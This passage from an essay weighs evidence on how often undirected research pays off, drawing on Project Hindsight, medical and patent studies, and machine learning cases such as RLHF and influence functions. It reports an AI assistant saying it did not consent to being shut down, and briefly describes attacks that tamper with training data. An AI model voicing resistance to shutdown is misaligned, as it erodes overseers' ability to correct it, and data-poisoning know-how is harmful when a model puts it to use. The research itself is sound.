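|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.14% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.14% | 0.06% |
| 400 | 200 | 3.5% | 3% |

The ratio of undirected to directed successes equals the ratio of their hit rates multiplied by the ratio of the numbers of papers. Here 14/6 = (0.14%/3%) × (10,000/200). The list of successes gives only the 14/6. With 200 directed papers, undirected research has the higher hit rate only if it produced fewer than 467 papers.

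Critics of curiosity-driven research can't use Hindsight's 0.3% as a hit rate either. Two events would be a hit rate of 10% if 20 undirected projects could have contributed to those weapons, but 0.01% if 20,000 could have.

Even someone who knows about survivorship bias can make this mistake. Isenson points out that Hindsight covered only successes, so managing research the way those projects did does not guarantee success elsewhere. He then assumes that other ways of managing research must have failed at least slightly more often, because less of their output had found a use. The teams had not counted the research that nobody used, so they could not have known whether this was true.

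Hindsight traced several important scientific contributions to people whose colleagues disagreed with their approach. In each case the researcher left the group, found new money and turned out to be right. Isenson concluded that every field needs several independent sources of funding. That may be good advice, but the tracing started from successes, so it would have missed any researchers who did the same but turned out to be wrong.

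Isenson's conclusion was much less dramatic where he knew how much had been spent. He compared the shares of events that came from universities, industry and the military's own laboratories with the shares of research funds they had received. The two sets of shares agreed to within a few percentage points, so no kind of organisation had been markedly more productive. Money is often a better denominator than the number of papers, because one directed project may cost as much as 20 undirected ones.

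Comparing successes with total spending does not show what the research was for. The military paid for about 85% of Hindsight's events with roughly 60% of the money that it, industry and other funders had spent. Per dollar, its research contributed about four times as much to weapons, as one would expect, since much of the other money had gone to different goals. Similarly, a low hit rate for safety would not show that undirected machine learning research was bad research, only that a funder who wants safety might do better elsewhere.

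The remedy is to choose the papers before knowing how they turned out. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes how medical researchers did this with 101 promising articles.

### Lists of machine learning successes

Suppose someone defends curiosity-driven research by listing 30 ideas from it that safety teams now use, all from a decade in which the field published 100,000 papers. If every entry is sound, at least 0.03% of the papers were useful for safety. If the list includes only a tenth of the successes, the rate is 0.3%. Finding more examples raises the minimum, but a list of 30 looks equally impressive whether the field published 1,000 papers or a million.

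The entries in a list depend on whether the tracer follows Hindsight's rules or those of TRACES. For the audit tool that grew out of Mara's compression step, a tracer following Hindsight's rules would compare it with the previous tool, and might record only the new training objective, which its makers devised for safety. A tracer following TRACES would continue back through Mara's module to backpropagation and early neural networks, and find mostly undirected research. The same choice arises for RLHF, which builds on older work that had no safety aim.

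Both tracers would miss the safety team that dropped its plan for a monitor because of Mara's results. Backward tracing starts from technology in use, and that monitor was never built. The method can find payoffs under the direct-use and descendant rules, but will miss most of those that count only under the guidance rule, which makes undirected research look worse than it is. Under the net-effect rule, it makes the research look better than it is, because a tracer who starts from safety tools never comes across the harm that the same idea did by making other systems more powerful.

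### Failures that people remember

Adding a list of failures to a list of successes does not give an accurate hit rate. In the invented case, 9,986 of the 10,000 undirected papers failed. Most of them never gave anybody hope of safer AI, so nobody would think to list them as disappointments. Suppose that 40 did raise such hopes, and that a critic remembers 21 of them. Adding these to the 14 successes gives 14 hits in 35, or 40%. The true rate is 0.14%, so a critic who wanted to show that undirected research rarely pays off would overestimate its hit rate almost 300 times.

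The two lists also come from different groups of papers. The list of failures includes only papers that once looked promising, while the list of successes includes papers whether or not anyone expected them to succeed. If only 4 of the 14 successes had looked promising beforehand, the success rate among promising papers would be 4 in 44, or 9%. That figure would be useful to a funder who backs only promising ideas, but it would be of little use for judging research done purely out of curiosity. Calculating it also requires a record of which papers looked promising at the time.

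Any collection of counter-cases also has a selection problem, since counter-cases are by definition lines of research that people expected to help. Capsule networks can be a counter-case because many people had heard of them. A few well-documented counter-cases can refute the claim that promising undirected research always eventually helps, but they can't show how often it fails.

Some remembered failures may not be failures. Isenson cites the Navaho missile as a reason Hindsight left failures out. It never entered service, but it was "a most prolific source of useful technology". He adds that disproving one hypothesis may matter as much as proving another, so perhaps only inconclusive research has failed, and that is hard to tell apart from unfinished research.

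### What a list can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to show that research without a practical aim can have benefits that nobody planned. In 1969 Liggins published a study, funded by the Wellcome Trust, of how certain steroids trigger labour in sheep. Lambs born early after the treatment had lungs full of air, while many of the untreated ones died because they could not breathe properly. A trial in pregnant women followed in 1972, and by 1999 doctors were giving the steroids widely. Grant and colleagues cite an estimate that the treatment could save between $16.5 million and $145.1 million a year in the United States, and they think that nobody could have predicted this in 1969.

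A detailed tracing can also show how an idea reached the people who used it. Hindsight's teams found that ideas often spread through personal contact between researchers and engineers. Undirected science more often reached its users through university courses, handbooks and laboratory instruments. A funder who wants more from curiosity-driven machine learning could therefore pay people to explain and organise old results, as Isenson recommended for weapons research. The tracing makes this reasonable to try, though it can't show how often the same efforts failed.

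Backward tracing may be most useful for measuring delay. The formula for a silent idea's remaining chances needs *m*, the average delay among ideas that eventually pay off, and tracers study exactly those ideas. In Hindsight, directed basic research took a median of nine years to enter a weapon's design, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. These figures are probably too low, because the search went back only to 1945 and so couldn't find the longest delays. When a field is growing quickly, recent successes also come disproportionately from recent papers, which makes the delay look shorter still. Tracing a few dozen AI safety tools without a fixed window, and allowing for the growth in publications, could give a better estimate of *m* than the citation studies offer, though it would leave out ideas that have yet to pay off.

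## Research followed forward from publication

A cohort is a set of research items that someone chooses before knowing how they turned out and then follows forward. It can give a hit rate because it includes failures as well as successes. In the invented field with 10,000 undirected papers and 14 successes, a scorer who checked 2,000 papers drawn at random would expect about 3 hits, or 0.15%, which is close to the true rate of 0.14%. The scorer can begin decades after publication, as long as nothing that happened after publication affects which papers are included.

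Following papers forward from publication takes a lot of work because few of them pay off. Someone who sampled only 500 papers would have about an even chance of finding no payoffs, and in that case could conclude only that the true rate is probably below 0.6%. To get a usable estimate, researchers therefore either follow work that looked promising at the start or have a computer check hundreds of thousands of items, and studies of medical research have tried both.

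### 101 promised treatments

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, followed articles published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading science journals, including Nature and Cell. According to Lovell-Badge (2013), in *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics*, they narrowed 25,190 articles to 562 by searching for words such as "therapy", "vaccine" and "clinical", then kept the 101 whose abstracts clearly promised an experimental treatment or preventive measure. They then looked for any randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and any clinical use up to October 2002.

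The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well.

| Outcome by October 2002 | Articles out of 101 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 19–36% |
| At least one favourable randomised trial | 19 | 19% | 12–28% |
| A licensed treatment | 5 | 5% | 2–11% |
| Extensive use | 1 | 1% | 0.2–5% |

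The treatment in extensive use was a class of drugs for high blood pressure and heart failure, the ACE inhibitors.

Promises that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom led to one later. This is the medical cut-off mentioned earlier, and it is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only the first study in people, which may come long before a treatment helps patients. The follow-up also ended 19 to 23 years after publication, so the researchers could track promises that had missed the cut-off for only about another decade.

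By the end, 74 of the 101 promises had never had a published randomised trial. Most of the failures were therefore ideas that nobody had tested in such a trial, and only a few had failed in one. In *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis (2004) writes that many investigators would blame poor links between laboratory and clinic. He suggests that the laboratory scientists may have promised too much because they had an oversimplified picture of most diseases, and that clinical research was often biased and unfocused.

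Evidence on stroke drugs makes it harder to assume that the untested ideas were the bad ones. Researchers had tried 1,026 agents against stroke in animals. Ioannidis reported in 2006 that the agents later tested in humans had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as the agents that were not. The agents chosen for human trials were apparently not the ones that had worked best in animals.

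Human testing came about eight times as fast when an author of the original article worked in industry (confidence interval 3 to 19). Ioannidis concludes that companies mostly develop lines of research they have been part of from the start. Companies may also have joined the more practical projects, so the figure does not show that an industry partner would have helped the other projects reach human testing.

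Some of the failures were censored cases, meaning that the count ended before they succeeded. By 2013 Lovell-Badge could add two successes. Regulators had approved two new rotavirus vaccines that built on research in the cohort, after the withdrawal of an earlier one, and had licensed eflornithine for sleeping sickness. He puts the total at 7 licensed treatments out of 101, at least 2 of them in wide use. He was writing for a group that defends animal research. He had no details of the 74 promises without a trial and could not check them, so his 7% is best read as a minimum.

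### "Highly promising" cancer research

Waters and Prasad applied a similar method to cancer in *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* (2021). They searched for articles from 1999 to 2009 that mentioned cancer and used one of the terms "highly promising", "groundbreaking", "landmark" or "breakthrough". They kept 88 articles, including reviews and commentaries, that described an experimental treatment or preventive measure. In 2020 they checked each claim against US drug approvals, Google and Prasad's experience as a practising cancer doctor.

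They also published a list pairing each adopted treatment with the claim it matched. Readers can use the list to score the same articles more strictly, as in the last row here.

| What counts as success | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors adopted a matching treatment | 17 of 88 articles | 19% | 12–29% |
| The same, counting repeated claims once | 12 of 70 claims | 17% | 10–28% |
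| The treatment lengthened patients' lives | 8 of 88 articles | 9% | 5–17% |
| The claim concerned the adopted drug itself | 5 of 88 articles | 6% | 2–13% |

The gap between 19% and 6% exists because Waters and Prasad gave articles credit for drugs of the same broad class. One article on how colon wounds heal after treatment with angiostatin, a substance that blocks the growth of blood vessels, counts as a success because regulators later approved bevacizumab, a different drug with the same effect. Three articles about dendritic cells, which help the immune system recognise its targets, all get credit for the same prostate cancer treatment. Even one of the five strict successes is doubtful, because it is a news item whose headline names the vaccine Cervarix, while the approval that counted was for its rival, Gardasil.

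This resembles the difference between the direct-use rule and the descendant rule, except that the descendant rule requires the new idea to derive from the old one. Two drugs being in the same class doesn't show that one derives from the other, since two groups can arrive at similar drugs independently.

Five of the 17 approvals came within nine months of the article, including one in the same month. Drug development takes far longer than that, so these articles were describing treatments that were nearly finished. Counting them is reasonable when measuring how often excited claims about cancer come true, which is roughly what Waters and Prasad were asking. An estimate of how often early research leads to a treatment should exclude them, which leaves 12 successes out of 83, or 14%.

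Waters and Prasad report a median delay of 4.4 years from claim to adoption. Their survival curve includes only the 17 adopted treatments, so it reaches 100%. If it included all 88 articles, there would be no median yet, because fewer than a fifth had succeeded after a median follow-up of 15 years. Even among the successes, leaving out the five that were nearly finished raises the median to about 6.5 years. A funder who took 4.4 years as the normal wait would give up too early on the slower half of the successes and wouldn't know how many projects never succeed.

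Industry money went with success here too: doctors had adopted 5 of 11 treatments with reported industry funding, and 6 of 59 without.

Other forward studies give similar figures. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, combined existing reviews and found that regulators had approved only 5% of the treatments tested in animals. *Animal to human translation* (2019) describes a study of highly cited animal experiments, about a third of which led to randomised trials. It also describes a follow-up of 51 applications to experiment on animals, which found very little use in medicine, but it warns that the follow-up's ten-year window may have been too short.

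A review of treatments for acute injuries has an even wider range of success rates than the cancer study. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) covers 1,257 experiments on small rodents, 20.0% of which led to human trials (interval 17.9–22.3%). Of 83 drug therapies that reached those trials, regulators had approved 3 as new drugs for the injury in question, or 3.6% (1.2–10.1%). They had approved another 4 with some qualification and 29 for a different condition. Counting all of these as successes gives 43%, but the 29 include statins, which doctors prescribe for cholesterol, a use that did not come from experiments on injured rats. The 3.6% covers only therapies that had already reached human trials, so the rate for all the experiments would be lower.

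### Hundreds of thousands of grants

Patents list earlier documents relevant to the invention, including scientific papers. Economists can match these lists to databases of papers and grants to score a large amount of research without reading it.

Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, followed 365,380 grants, nearly all those that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made between 1980 and 2007. Unlike the 101 articles, these grants were not chosen for promising a treatment, so they come much closer to representing research as a whole. Of the grants, 8.4% were directly acknowledged in patents, and 31% produced papers cited in private-sector patents. Counting only patents on drugs that reached the market, under 1% were directly acknowledged and 5% produced cited papers. The hit rate for the same grants therefore ranges from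 under 1% to 31%, depending on what counts as a hit.

Li and two co-authors of a later study, together with the economist Matthew Clancy, started with approved drugs and traced them back to NIH funding. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* (2025) reports that they examined 557 drugs approved in the United States between 2000 and 2023, and that 59.4% had a patent citing at least one paper the NIH had helped to fund. The hit rate is the share of grants linked to a marketed drug, which is only about one in twenty, though a defender of the NIH would naturally quote the larger number.

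The later study also used old peer-review scores to identify the grants that the NIH would have cut if its budget had been 40% smaller (Clancy, *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*). Just over half of the drugs had a patent citing work from at least one of those grants. The share fell to 11.7% when at least a quarter of the patent's citations had to be to such work, and only 14 drugs, or 2.5%, had a patent that directly acknowledged one of the grants.

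For a dispute about curiosity, the comparison of basic with applied grants is the most interesting part of the 2017 study. Li and colleagues knew that nobody agrees on what "basic" means, so they split the grants in several ways:

- Patents cited work from 35% of the grants that concerned a disease and 30% of those that did not.
- Grants that involved human subjects or patients did almost exactly as well as grants that did not, though the latter went on gaining links to marketed drugs after the former had levelled off.
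- Grants that answered an NIH call for work on a particular problem did about as well as projects that researchers had proposed themselves, with slightly more links to marketed drugs.
- Among grants that did not concern a disease, work on simple organisms was almost as likely to lead to a patent as work on more complex ones.

They conclude that basic research was nearly as productive as applied research, and that there is little evidence that it was much more productive. This is evidence against the view that undirected work is nearly worthless, but the result doesn't apply directly to machine learning. Even the most basic NIH grants had to satisfy reviewers at an agency whose purpose is health, and researchers applying to such an agency have good reason to propose projects with some medical interest. The closest parallel would be a safety funder that lets its grantees choose their own questions,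 whereas most undirected machine learning research isn't selected for its relevance to safety.

The European Research Council funds research in all fields and describes it as curiosity-driven. Its *New study reveals how frontier research spurs patented inventions* (2023) reports that more than 40% of 6,671 projects had produced research that patents later cited. In a later council report (2025), researchers on only 10% to 13% of projects said they had applied for patents of their own. The council has an interest in high numbers, but the gap between the two measures is much like the one at the NIH. *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports that patent applications cited the council's papers after 3.7 years on average, and sometimes after 10 or 12. Like the 4.4 years for cancer, this average leaves out papers that nobody had cited yet, and researchers on the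 newest projects had only a few years to publish.

Counting indirect links produces much higher rates. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones connected papers to patents through chains of citations, so a paper could count if a patent cited another paper that cited it. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes their finding that 80% of research articles with any citations linked forward to a later patent, and that 61% of patents linked back to an article.

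Counting indirect citations raises the rate quickly. Suppose that patents directly cite 5% of papers, and that 20 later papers cite the one in question. If those 20 are independent, the chance that patents cite at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even though nobody has made more use of the research. The 80% figure also leaves out papers with no citations at all, which are the most likely failures.

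### What a citation is worth

Arts and Melluso explain in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting* that patent citations mainly mark the legal limits of an invention and were never meant to record where the inventor's ideas came from. In surveys, inventors said that roughly 50% to 70% of the papers their patents cited had not been important to the invention. Of the patents whose inventors did rely on science, 30% to 65% cited no papers.

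Errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total. Suppose inventors used 10 of 100 papers, and their patents cite 5 of those and 5 others that they did not use. Counting citations still gives the correct rate of 10%. But the errors need not cancel in a comparison between two kinds of research. Arts and Melluso found that when a patent uses a paper's ideas, it is more likely to cite the paper if the paper is recent and close to the invention in subject. Basic research is often neither, so citations may undercount it, and the basic grants in the NIH study may have been more useful than they look.

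To get around this, Arts and Melluso searched the full text of 7.7 million US patents for terms that first appeared in scientific papers. Only 22% of the patents cited a paper, but 96% contained at least one such term. The cited papers were on average 10 years old, while the ideas behind the terms were on average 46 years old. This method finds older influences that citations miss, but it counts too much to serve as a hit rate, since a patent may mention a scientific term like polypropylene only because the invention has a plastic part.

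A different improvement is to weigh payoffs by value, so that one enormous success counts for more than a hundred trivial ones. *Spillovers from Science* (2026), a working paper by Anna Valero, Arjun Shah, Dennis Verhoeven and a co-author who writes as mondpanther, introduces a measure called Science Rank. It divides the private value of each patented invention among the papers the invention builds on, following citations between patents and papers. This would suit the argument that a few huge successes account for most of the value of basic science. But Science Rank still depends on citations, and a patent's value to its owner is a poor measure of safety.

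None of these methods shows what would have happened without the research, a comparison the net-effect rule requires. MIT News reports the 2025 study's warning that a citation does not mean the drug "could never have been developed in its absence". Li and colleagues point out that citations can also understate a grant's effect, because they leave out the people it trained, who may later do useful work on something else.

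Using papers instead of patents would not solve the problem for machine learning. Arts and Melluso cite a survey in which 9,000 academics judged that more than half of the papers they had cited had only a minor influence on their work. A citation in a safety paper is a good reason to look for a payoff, but to confirm one, a scorer would have to find the method in use or a decision that it changed.

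### What carries over to machine learning

This method is easy to apply to machine learning. A scorer could collect every paper from a few conferences, for example from 2014 to 2016, whose abstract promised more understandable or more reliable systems, and look for each idea in current safety practice. The medical studies also give the scorer good reason to publish how each claim was matched to an outcome, because readers can then apply a stricter rule, as they can with the cancer articles.

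The medical cohorts consist of articles whose authors had promised a treatment or preventive measure, or had called the work a breakthrough. They are a fair comparison for counter-cases, which also looked promising at the start. If 96 of 101 promises in leading journals had produced no licensed treatment after about twenty years, it should be no surprise that promising ideas in machine learning also came to nothing. But most undirected research is published without any promise about safety, and these cohorts don't cover research of that kind.

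This mistake has already been made in medicine. William Crowley, commenting on the 2003 study, divided the one widely used treatment it found by the roughly 25,000 articles in the original search and got 0.004%. Campaigners against animal experiments then repeated that figure as the share of all such experiments that benefit human health. Lovell-Badge objects that nobody had followed 25,089 of the articles. Crowley himself noted that the search had also missed articles in the same journals on cloning growth hormone and cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals, which had led to successful treatments.

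The 25,089 articles that researchers didn't follow could easily have led to more licensed treatments than the 101 promising ones they did. If just 0.1% of the unfollowed articles led to one, that would be 25 treatments, five times as many as the 101 produced, and the rate for all 25,190 articles would be about 0.12%. If none of the unfollowed articles did, the overall rate would be 0.02%. The cohort is consistent with both rates, so its 5% can't be used to estimate how often research that starts without a practical promise leads to a treatment.

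Software is also much cheaper to test than a drug, since a test needs no animals, patients or licence. The medical figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Of the 27 promises that reached a randomised trial, 5 (19%) led to a licence. If all 101 had been tested, and the untested ideas had been as good as the tested ones, about 19 would have led to a licence. That is probably too high, since people presumably tested some of the better ideas first, although the stroke results suggest they were not very good at picking them. Cheap testing should therefore shorten the wait and raise the share of promising machine learning ideas that succeed, though by less than a factor of four if medicine is any guide.

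Success is harder to identify for a safety method than for a drug. A drug licence is public and dated, whereas an AI company may adopt a method without telling anyone, or announce one that it barely uses. Patents would help even less than they do in medicine. Sampat, in *Taking Stock*, considers patents and citations more informative about innovation in the life sciences than in other fields.

Even a licence can be weak evidence that a treatment helps patients. For 12 of the 17 adopted cancer treatments, the main outcome in the trial was a substitute for survival, such as how long a tumour went without growing. Safety benchmarks are also substitutes, so a scorer who accepts a better benchmark result as a payoff will count some methods as successes even though they don't protect anyone.

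Diseases also stay around longer than AI systems do. A treatment for high blood pressure that took 20 years to develop still had patients who needed it, but a safety tool that took as long might have no systems left to protect.

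## Machine learning ideas that returned, and one that has not

A cohort of ideas gives a success rate, but it reduces each idea to a success or a failure. Whether a single idea counts as a success over several decades depends on the date and the scoring rule. Researchers at some point doubted influence functions, the geometry of word vectors and learning from human preferences, and AI safety researchers now work with all three, while capsule networks have not made a similar comeback.

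### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score and hard for cleaning a table. From about 2009, researchers in robotics and related fields let people supply the reward instead. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built TAMER, which learned a reward function from a human trainer's feedback. Riad Akrour's group asked people to compare whole runs of a program's behaviour. These researchers wanted to let people teach machines without programming them, and safety was not one of their aims.

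These methods worked on small problems. Akrour's group had to describe the important features of each task by hand, and Aaron Wilson's group tested a similar method on simulated human answers. Paul Christiano, who later worked on the idea at OpenAI, recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Many alignment researchers agreed. A modern system may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to rate in full.

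Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a way to need far less rating. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices, and the program then practises against the reward model instead of the person. If the reward model gives the clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

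e^(*R*₁) / (e^(*R*₁) + e^(*R*₂)).

A lead of 1 means the person should pick the first clip about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Statisticians have used this formula since 1952, and chess ratings use the same idea. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, and most of the standard tasks needed five hours of their time or less. They needed about an hour to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody knew how to write a reward.

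Christiano and colleagues said they hoped to reduce the risk that an AI system's objectives differ from what people want. That motive makes their paper safety-directed research, so the undirected work to score is the research that came before it.

In mid-2017, a prototype that applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models did not look good enough to scale up. OpenAI's first full project of this kind took until 2019, and the company later used the method in ChatGPT. Companies still use reinforcement learning as part of training models to behave well. Nearly all the harmlessness exercises Anthropic used to train Claude 4 were plain conversations. The company later added descriptions of software tools to these exercises and varied the instructions. The tools were useless for the requests, but the change substantially reduced misaligned behaviour when the model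 acted as an agent.

### Whether RLHF made AI safer

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that a far-sighted person trying only to build more capable AI would have written very similar RLHF papers. OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano and others had meant RLHF as a first step towards better ways for people to check AI systems, but Ngo thinks the next step more or less never came. He is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he objects to giving great power to people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals.

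Christiano still defends the work. He thinks it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before someone has built the basic solution and seen where it fails. Two proposals more ambitious than RLHF build directly on it: debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. He also thinks the harm was small, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

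Habryka disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. By the end of the exchange, Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

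They disagreed more about how much of this was due to RLHF. Habryka credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect, which would make RLHF's share close to zero. Habryka and Ngo both cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in early 2023, which apparently had no RLHF and produced alarming answers. This is the most relevant evidence either side offered, but it is a single product, and Habryka was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

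The claim that somebody else would have developed RLHF also needs care. If it is true, *h* is large in the net-effect formula, (1 − *b*)*B* − (1 − *h*)*H*, and the harm term is close to zero. But *b* is then large too, because anyone else who developed RLHF would also have brought its safety benefits. Ngo adds that the "somebody else" was probably another group of safety-motivated researchers giving the same excuse. If any one of three such teams would have developed RLHF without the other two, each can truthfully say that its absence would have changed nothing, even though together they caused all of the harm.

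Neither Christiano nor Habryka put a number on the benefit, so even if they agreed on the delay, they could not tell whether the net effect was good. Christiano conceded that much of the follow-up work needed larger models than he had expected, and that people could have waited. He also thinks the better argument against safety researchers is that they helped train large language models, with or without RLHF.

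### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a result would change if one data point counted for slightly more or less. Frank Hampel described the idea in 1974, and Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed it around 1980, so that statisticians could see which observations most affected their conclusions.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into modern machine learning. They wanted to explain a model's prediction by finding the training examples most responsible for it. One could remove an example, train the model again and compare, but this is far too slow to repeat for every example. The influence of a training example *z* on the model's error for a test example *t* is approximately

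−∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *L* is the error, and the gradient ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the error on *z* responds to small changes in the model's internal settings. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the error on the rest of the training data rises as those settings change in each direction. A negative result means that giving *z* more weight would reduce the error on *t*, so *z* was helpful. Koh and Liang showed that the estimates matched actual retraining for a simple statistical model and a small image network. They proposed using the estimates to debug models and find wrong labels, and also used them to design tampered training images that make a model fail.

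The method's low point came three years later, when Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested it more widely in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They noted that the small image network had only 2,600 parameters, or adjustable settings. They ranked training examples by estimated influence and by the effect of retraining. For a tiny network that classifies flowers, the correlation between the rankings was 0.97 when training included a standard penalty on large parameters, but 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the method also did worse on deeper networks. Someone scoring the method in 2020 could reasonably have recorded it as a failure.

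Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that researchers had been wrong to compare the estimates with the results of retraining from scratch. A retrained network may end up with quite different parameters even if the data hardly change. The usual estimates come closer to showing how the trained network would change if it lost one example while its predictions stayed about the same. Bae and colleagues split the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Three arose because the estimates and retraining measure different things. The other two were calculation errors, and they were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

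Changing the question after the method failed its test led to something new because it gave researchers a definite target for their estimates, even though such a change looks like the kind of rescue that Lakatos called degenerating. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) checked a much faster approximation against that target. They used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest earlier application was to a model with 300 million. They worked with Anthropic and said they wanted to understand the risks of such models.

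One question Grosse and colleagues studied was why an AI assistant had said that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was from a novel in which the computer Hal talks with a crew member who is about to leave it behind, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. This suggests that the larger model drew on the theme of survival and not just on matching words. However, the researchers searched only a fraction of the training data and did not test whether their new target captures what people want to know about training.

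Later results are mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions perform poorly in most settings, and a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that the original form of the method works poorly in practice. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran the cleanest test. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew which sentences had taught it. They then checked the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest. For one pattern, up to 86% of these were the right kind. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for words like "himself", where a simple keyword search scored 100%. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant.

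In 2026 influence functions are still a research tool that researchers are trying to improve, and no AI company appears to rely on them for safety checks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses them to study how models learn grammar, and *Explaining undesirable model behavior* proposes using them to trace harmful answers to sources such as state propaganda. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes an attack that uses them to choose and alter training data, although it worked reliably only on image models.

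Nobody had a large language model to study until about 2020, so the 49 years between Hampel and the Anthropic study overstate the delay. Researchers used the method this way only three or four years after it became possible.

### Directions in word vectors

Language software commonly represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig found orderly relationships among the word vectors of a network trained to predict text. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen". The researchers wanted better language software, and nobody seems to have expected the discovery to help with safety.

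Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 that the usual analogy test excluded the three words in the question as answers. Without this rule, the nearest word was often one of those three, so the arithmetic was less exact than it had seemed.

The broader idea, that a network may represent a property as a direction in its internal activity, did better. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used simple classifiers called linear probes to measure what each layer of an image network had learned. A probe finds a direction *w* that separates examples with a property from examples without it, then scores new activity *h* by how far *h* extends along *w*. Researchers can also steer a model along such a direction by replacing *h* with *h* + *aw*, where *a* sets the strength. Alex Turner, whose grant for impact measures Habryka had backed, and several colleagues steered a language model this way in 2023.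 They subtracted its activity on one prompt, such as "Hate", from its activity on another, such as "Love", and added the result while the model was writing.

By 2026 researchers had combined this work with influence functions. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) looked for the training examples that had taught a model harmful traits. Ordinary influence functions start from one test answer and tend to pick out training examples that share its words. Kowal and colleagues started instead from a direction that represented the trait, taken from a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and got better results. They also showed mathematically that scoring the training data with a simple probe approximates their method, and this shortcut ran more than 20 times as fast. In one experiment they trained a model on only the 5% of a set of conversations that the probe scored as safest. It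 followed instructions as well as a model trained on the whole set and gave fewer harmful answers. The shortcut worked less well when the training data differed greatly from the test situations.

Rosser and Lee compared probes with influence functions in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture makes a model behave badly in general. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model without them.

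| How they chose what to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| A language model that read each example | 5,837 | 0% |

The method based on changes in internal activity removed fewer risky examples than influence functions, but left half as many misaligned answers. This is a poor result for influence functions, which are supposed to find the examples that matter most. Probes did well, but asking another AI model to read the data did better.

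None of these methods helped much with most of a chat assistant's ordinary habits. Rosser and Lee tried to stop a model from telling people that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained such a phrase, but removing the 10% of examples that each method ranked highest made no difference. Filtering clearly reduced only one habit, refusing harmful requests. Researchers still use probes for this kind of work. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* applies them to a harmful behaviour that arose by itself when the language model OLMo 2 was trained on preference comparisons. *Steering by Influence* (2026) instead uses influence functions to build steering directions.

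### Capsule networks and the hardware lottery

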